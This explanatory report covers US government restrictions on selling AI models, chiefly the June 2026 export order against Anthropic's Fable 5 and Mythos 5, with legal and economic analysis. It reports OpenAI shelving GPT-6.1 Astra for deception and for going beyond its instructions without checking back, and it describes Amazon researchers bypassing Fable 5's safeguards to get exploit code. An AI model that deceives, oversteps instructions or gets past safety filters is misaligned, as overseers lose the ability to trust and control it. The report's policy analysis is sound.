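# Government restrictions on the sale of AI models and their economic effects

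## What it means to restrict the sale of an AI model

A government restricts the sale of an AI model when it limits to whom, where, when or in what form a company may offer it. The limit can be a written order, a licence requirement or pressure from officials. The United States first restricted a model already on general sale in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sell such models to businesses and the public.

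A model consists of weights, which are numbers calculated during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model, so the effect of a restriction depends heavily on whether anyone other than the seller ever gets them.

### What the customer buys

When a company sells an AI model, the model usually stays on computers that the company owns or rents. Subscribers pay a regular fee and type requests into a website or an app. Anthropic sells its models this way to individuals, teams and large companies.

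Software developers more often buy API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and the seller charges for each token that passes through it. A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and English text averages roughly three-quarters of a word per token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the text the customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model returns). A program that sends 200,000 tokens of contracts and gets back a 10,000-token summary therefore costs its owner $2 ($1.60 for input and $0.40 for output). The same page describes engineering work that runs for days and involves hundreds of copies of the model. A job that produced 100 million output tokens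 would cost $4,000 for the output alone.

Customers can also access the model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft. The weights are then stored on the cloud company's computers, and in some arrangements the cloud company also manages the service. Stopping the sale therefore requires the cloud company to act as well.

Under a licence to run a model, by contrast, the customer receives a copy of the weights and runs it on its own machines. This suits an organisation whose network is not connected to the internet. The seller can end the contract, but it must trust the customer to delete the copy unless it has built in a technical lock.

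Some companies give away their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The developers of these open-weight models earn their money elsewhere, if at all. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed such a release in July 2025, he said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to do so before the release.

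### The forms a restriction can take

A limit by buyer confines the model to approved organisations. The seller has to verify each applicant's identity, check that the account's users belong to the organisation, and keep everyone else out. This is difficult. Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to its model Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson, reports that some users in a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement. Still, sellers have learned to do this vetting routinely. By October 2026 Anthropic was taking applications from security teams for three levels of access.

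A limit by nationality is harder for a seller to enforce than a limit by country. The seller can guess a customer's country from a billing address, a payment card or an internet connection, though a determined user can disguise all of these. But location does not establish nationality, since a French engineer may work in Chicago and an American in Paris. To check nationality, the seller would need identity documents from every user, including each employee who works through a corporate account. Running the computing only in the United States, which Anthropic offers for an extra 10 per cent, does not help, because the seller still does not know who typed the request. A nationality rule can thus work as a full ban if the seller cannot tell which users are foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everybody when it received its order in June 2026. The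 law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

Governments can also limit which version or capabilities of a model a company may sell. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, show how a seller might comply. In Fable 5, automatic filters look for risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered this switch, according to early Anthropic figures reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Vetted partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity and biology filters.

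A capability limit probably has little effect on most customers, but the filters also block some legitimate work. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users had found them too broad. It also had to keep customers' data for 30 days to look for abuse, which some customers disliked. Users also find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the safeguards miss it, and Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent them all. A seller can therefore comply with a rule that requires it to make a capability much harder to reach, but if the rule requires that nobody ever reach it, the seller has little choice but to withdraw the model.

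A limit by date is the easiest to obey before a launch because the company only has to wait. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages so that people could study each version before the next. It also describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before any other outside users get access. Some limits have no fixed end. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that, in the June case, an official wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks.

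A delay still hurts the seller, because a frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many competitors would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a three-month delay uses up a quarter to half of the time when the model has few rivals.

Under a full ban, the seller of an unreleased model need only keep it off the market. If the model is already on sale, the seller must close subscribers' access, block API requests and get the cloud companies to do the same. Customers' programs that request the model by name can fail until someone switches them to a different one. If customers hold licensed copies, the seller must get them back or make sure they are destroyed. If the model has open weights, a government can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it cannot recall those that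 people have already downloaded.

### Limits on sale, training, internal use and customers' use

Governments and companies can restrict an AI model at points other than its sale, and people often confuse these restrictions in public debate. Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model, Heron, and plans a successor, Heron 2. The table shows how each of four rules would affect Alder if it were the only one in force.

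| Rule | May Alder sell Heron? | May Alder train Heron 2? | May Alder's staff use Heron? | May customers use Heron for any lawful task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sale | No | Yes | Yes | There are no customers |
| Ban on training larger models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on internal use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on use in weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, weapons work is off limits |

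A ban on sale and a ban on training have very different economic effects. A ban on sale immediately ends Alder's income from Heron, but its engineers can still use the model in their own research. A ban on training doesn't affect this year's sales, but it hurts Alder later, when competitors release something better and Alder has nothing new to offer.

OpenAI has imposed two of the narrower limits on itself, neither of which by itself took a product away from customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding monitoring and new tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest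 planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

A seller can also limit how customers use its models, and the US government has objected to such limits as a customer. Anthropic refused to give the US military unconditional use of its models. According to RUSI, the dispute concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told government agencies to stop using its technology.

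Some measures fit more than one row of the table. The June 2026 order, for example, restricted internal use as well as sales because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

### When the company itself holds a model back

Companies also withhold models without being ordered to. The best-known case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April 2026. It said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access.

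Opinions differed on whether this was caution or marketing. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted accusations that Anthropic was overhyping its product, while the programmer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off (Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). The flaws the model found support Willison's view. Mythos Preview discovered a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed the bug. Even if the danger is real, Anthropic may still have welcomed the publicity.

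Anthropic gave up the mass market for Mythos Preview but still planned to sell it to a small group of partners at a high price. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Those prices are two and a half times what Fable 5 cost at its launch in June.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not launch the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have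 ordered the company to withhold it.

OpenAI probably lost little compared with what a recall would have cost, because customers had not yet built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra. The company also had another recent model to sell, GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI started releasing it on 3 September, at first only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

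Companies can reverse these decisions themselves. Anthropic could widen access to Mythos Preview when it judged its safeguards ready, and OpenAI can reconsider GPT-6.1 Astra whenever it likes. A company under a government restriction needs the government's permission, and it may not know what would satisfy the government.

One episode from spring 2026 falls between the two. Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. At the end of April, an anonymous administration official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson that the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan. The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials were worried about security and, as a big customer might, also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the additional organisations without slowing the government's own use.

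No formal order to Anthropic appears in these reports, so in principle the company could have gone ahead. But it was already fighting the supply chain designation in court, and RUSI argues that such a company has little leverage to refuse a request. Such pressure counts as a sales restriction if it changes what the company does, which is hard to establish from outside. On 2 June, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number in the reported plan. The objection therefore did not stop the expansion permanently, but it may have delayed it by a month or so and given officials a say in which organisations were included, though Anthropic has not said so.

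### Financial terms

Revenue is the money a company takes in from customers over a period, before subtracting costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for a model seller is mostly the computing needed to answer requests. If a company sells a million output tokens for $40 and spends $16 to produce them (the cost is invented), its gross margin is 60 per cent. The company has to pay for research, training and most salaries from what remains, or from investors' money.

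Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. Fast-growing companies like to quote it because it is much larger than their revenue over the past year. The Next Web reported that in May 2026 Anthropic gave a run rate of over $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month, compared with revenue of roughly $10 billion for all of 2025. Annual revenue will match the run rate only if sales continue at their present pace, which a sales restriction puts in doubt.

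Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, such as data centres and the chips inside them. An AI company pays for these up front and earns the money back slowly, so it depends on being able to sell its models in the meantime.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the public on a stock exchange. The company must first file with the securities regulator a prospectus that sets out its finances and the risks investors must know about. Anthropic filed its prospectus confidentially in the first week of June 2026, days before the government ordered it to cut off foreign users of its newest models.

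## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5 for vetted partners. It switched both off on the night of 12 June after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department, and brought them back in stages after the government relented on 26 and 30 June.

According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew about the launch in advance. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told officials the date several times and they had not objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

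However, some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

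### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells its models. In launch week, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

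Herrera and Nolan heard this version from sources familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have volunteered the warning. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10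 p.m.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specific exports. The department cited a 2018 export control law. Nobody had previously used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's wording, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States. Because it also covered every destination abroad,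 it appears to have covered Americans overseas too, so that Anthropic could provide the models without a licence only to, roughly, Americans at home.

The order took effect immediately on a Friday evening, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify customers' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A mistake could have led to the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that the letter threatened. Even a service limited to Americans would have had to run without Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the order also covered.

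Transformer's report on the order argues that the government wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export law because it was available, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. The report is probably right about the aim, since officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether and the worldwide shutdown had the same result.

### The dispute over the danger

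David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account in a post the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks also said that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon could not be minor, and denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier fights with the government.

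Other officials gave other reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, though Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Semafor reported suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access, but could not establish the basis for them. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass, and that it blocks use of its products from China. The official who wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems set a condition that Anthropic could do little to meet, even if it managed to patch the bypass.

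Anthropic called the finding narrow and the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night. The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit reproduced the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If those results are right, attackers could still do everything in the report with other models after Fable 5 was suspended.

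Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but outside experts mostly sided with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

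These tests don't resolve the government's reasonable worry that the next bypass might have reached something worse. Only the safeguards kept the public from Mythos's abilities, and Amazon had got past them in one place within days. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's bypass had not gone beyond that margin. It also warned that recalling models over findings this small would in effect halt new releases across the industry. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

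Anthropic has the better evidence on the specific finding, but its handling of the request is harder to defend. It could have paused access while it investigated, even though a company can't be expected to design, train and test a new filter in 90 minutes. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access", a claim nobody can check now. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence and that it considered the bypass harmless.

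### What went off and who noticed

Anthropic disabled only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, so any estimate of the order's cost has to account for customers who could switch to them. Fortune (2026) reported that a million tokens on Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output at launch, double what Anthropic charged for its standard Opus model. A customer who moved a $10,000 job from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and used the same number of tokens would have paid about $5,000, so Anthropic would have lost about half the revenue from that job.

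Customers also had a fairly close substitute. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8, the next-best model from any company, on an index of benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Four points may understate the difference on long, difficult jobs, for which Anthropic recommended Fable 5. Few customers can have built much on the model in three days. The episode is therefore a poor guide to the cost of banning a model that businesses have relied on for a year, or of banning everything a company sells.

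Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably includes everyone who could have selected the model, many of whom may never have tried it. Herrera and Nolan found Amazon employees who regretted missing their chance to try it.

There is little documented evidence of actual disruption. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, but Nolan's report gives no details of any harm. *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Anthropic was offering refunds to subscribers until 20 June and that many who had paid $220 could get only half of it back. The article relies on users' posts, so it is better evidence that people complained than of how many lost money.

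Organisations using Mythos for defence had less choice, because Opus 4.8 could not fully replace it for that work. Earlier in June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The European Union was offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order cancelled the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American companies.

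### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan found that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no company knows how to build. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous a bypass was. If both reports are accurate, the government had begun to accept guardrails that could sometimes be bypassed.

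Anthropic also changed who represented it in the talks. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced friction.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown to allow Mythos 5 back for a limited group. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic now had to confirm only that a user belonged to a listed institution, which removed the sorting problem that had caused the worldwide shutdown. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

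The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for four days the government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable 5. Officials may have trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's filters. On the same day as the letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

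Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Cloud companies' customers regained access slightly later. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed credits.

Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic had restored the model to the approved American organisations, but said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve those partners, yet the government seems to have kept some influence over who could buy the model after the formal order ended.

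### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new filter to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and that blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead. The filter also catches harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement made Fable 5 less useful to paying customers.

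According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the case for the original order looks weaker, because the government's own testers considered the old safeguards strong.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises three commitments that Lutnick listed in his letter of 30 June. Anthropic would proactively look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

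Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to the models and their safeguards, with company staff to help the testers. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant safeguard bypasses, share its reports on attackers before publication, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of existing cooperation, but Anthropic did not say which were new.

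Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. On 12 June the two sides argued over whether the finding was "serious", and an agreed scale might have given them more useful criteria.

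### What remains undisclosed

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's reading of the 30 June letter, notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A customer deciding whether to build on Fable 5 therefore cannot tell what would count as a breach and has no assurance of being warned of one.

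It is also unclear why the government changed its mind. The new filter addressed the bypass Amazon had found, but it could not have resolved the suspicion about China or the concern about the government's own defences. Officials may have dropped those worries, resolved them in ways they have not disclosed, or never been very worried. Neither side has explained how the talks moved from a demand for unbreakable guardrails to a filter that covers one technique.

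In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic cited the June order and told investors that similar actions could occur in the future, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company warned that such actions could significantly harm its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever their outcome.

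## The legal powers to stop a sale, and their limits

Congress has passed no law on when the government may take an AI model off the market, so officials have relied on older statutes. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic used export law, which governs what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon used procurement law, which governs what the government and its contractors buy. Neither gives officials a general power to stop sales to the American public.

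### The law behind the June letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The section authorises the department to set interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies essential to national security. It also requires public notice and comment when officials identify such technologies, which gives a challenger an argument against a control imposed suddenly by private letter.

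The other was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the department's detailed rules under the act. This section lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. The power covers any item subject to the regulations, including items the bureau has never put on a control list.

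A government department normally publishes a rule when it wants to bind a whole industry. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, and takes effect at once. Competitors can still sell similar products, and may not know about the letter because the department does not publish it.

The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). These letters usually concern particular buyers and often precede a public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains.

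The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person, so a French hospital needed a licence just as a Chinese spy agency would have. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave some basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every country and every use.

Export law also doesn't cover sales to Americans inside the United States. The June order stopped those sales only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were American. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. If it builds a working check, a second letter might cut off only foreigners. That would cost Anthropic less, but a government that wanted the model off the market entirely would need another legal power.

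### Whether a model is controlled technology

The order was lawful only if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were commodities, software or technology, the three categories that the export regulations cover. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The blueprint for a jet engine qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify anything that Anthropic's models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations do list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and did not refer to AI.

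The government's case depends on what it was trying to control. Rozenshtein considers the case clearest for model weights, because they are the actual technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set a partial precedent in January 2025 by putting certain model weights on the control list, though the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

A control on model weights would affect almost none of Anthropic's customers, because API customers never receive the weights. It would restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, though, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem that worried the government.

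Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. If a model writes working code for a cyberattack, that code may be information necessary for using attack tools that the regulations already cover. Rozenshtein thinks this reading is arguable, but it would cover only the dangerous answers, and most customers want things like contract summaries and routine programming. To justify cutting off all foreign customers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about in June.

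### Whether remote use is an export

Even if a model is controlled technology, a licence is required only to export it, and a customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 receives only the text it generates.

For years Commerce treated this kind of service as outside export law. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export, as long as the customer does not receive source code or controlled technology. Companies throughout the industry relied on those opinions, and Mayer Brown noted at the end of June 2026 that they were still on the bureau's website.

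An advisory opinion is not a regulation, and an agency may change its position. However, courts generally expect an agency that reverses a settled position to acknowledge the change and give reasons, and a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to do that.

Critics of the order also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 act to let the bureau control remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not very strong, because legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they record the department's own reading of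 its rules.

The government's best reply is probably that a frontier model differs from the software in those opinions. Using a word processor over the internet reveals nothing sensitive, but someone who gets past a model's safeguards might receive a usable weapon. That argument treats the dangerous answer as the export, so it supports requiring a licence only for dangerous answers. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework for the June order "at least facially plausible". The framework seems more plausible for a narrower order than for the one Lutnick sent, though judges defer heavily to the government on national security and might have upheld his order anyway.

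### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, took the order to court. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and they lost access to the model they worked with. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026).

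Legion filed its complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June as case No. 1:26-cv-02225. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to block its enforcement in the meantime.

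The last of the three grounds would have been difficult to argue because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export statute or violated the Constitution.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

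A short restriction is hard to test in court, because the government can end it before a judge rules and then argue that there is nothing left to decide. The State Department made this argument in a long-running case about export limits on files for 3-D-printed guns, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas recounts in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Courts sometimes still hear such cases if the same dispute is likely to recur, but Legion did not pursue its case that far.

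Anthropic would have been the natural plaintiff, since the letter was addressed to it and it had the most to lose. It negotiated instead and got its models back in 18 days. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also get faster and better results by negotiating. But no court ruled on Commerce's legal theory, so Commerce can still use it against the next company.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

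Commerce addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time with a public rule. The rule concerns advanced chips and the servers that contain them, not AI models, although the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) could suggest otherwise. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

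The new section 744.24 of the export regulations took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach it. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among data centres that function as one system.

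The rule can also apply to chips already abroad, if a data centre's owner transfers them or starts using them for these customers. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

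None of this requires a company to get a licence before selling access to a model. The rule removes model weights from the control list by formally repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that covered them (Morrison Foerster). The repeal probably doesn't prevent another letter like the one in June, since section 744.22 can apply to items not on the list.

The rule also avoids the legal difficulty of the June order, because Commerce did not have to claim that using a computer from abroad is itself an export. The licence requirement applies to shipping or transferring the chip, and remote use matters only as the purpose of the shipment. This method works poorly against a company like Anthropic, whose models can serve foreign customers from chips that never leave the United States.

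### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

Any customer may stop buying a product. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further and tried to stop other companies from buying Anthropic's.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to drop Anthropic. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The ban covered even work unrelated to defence.

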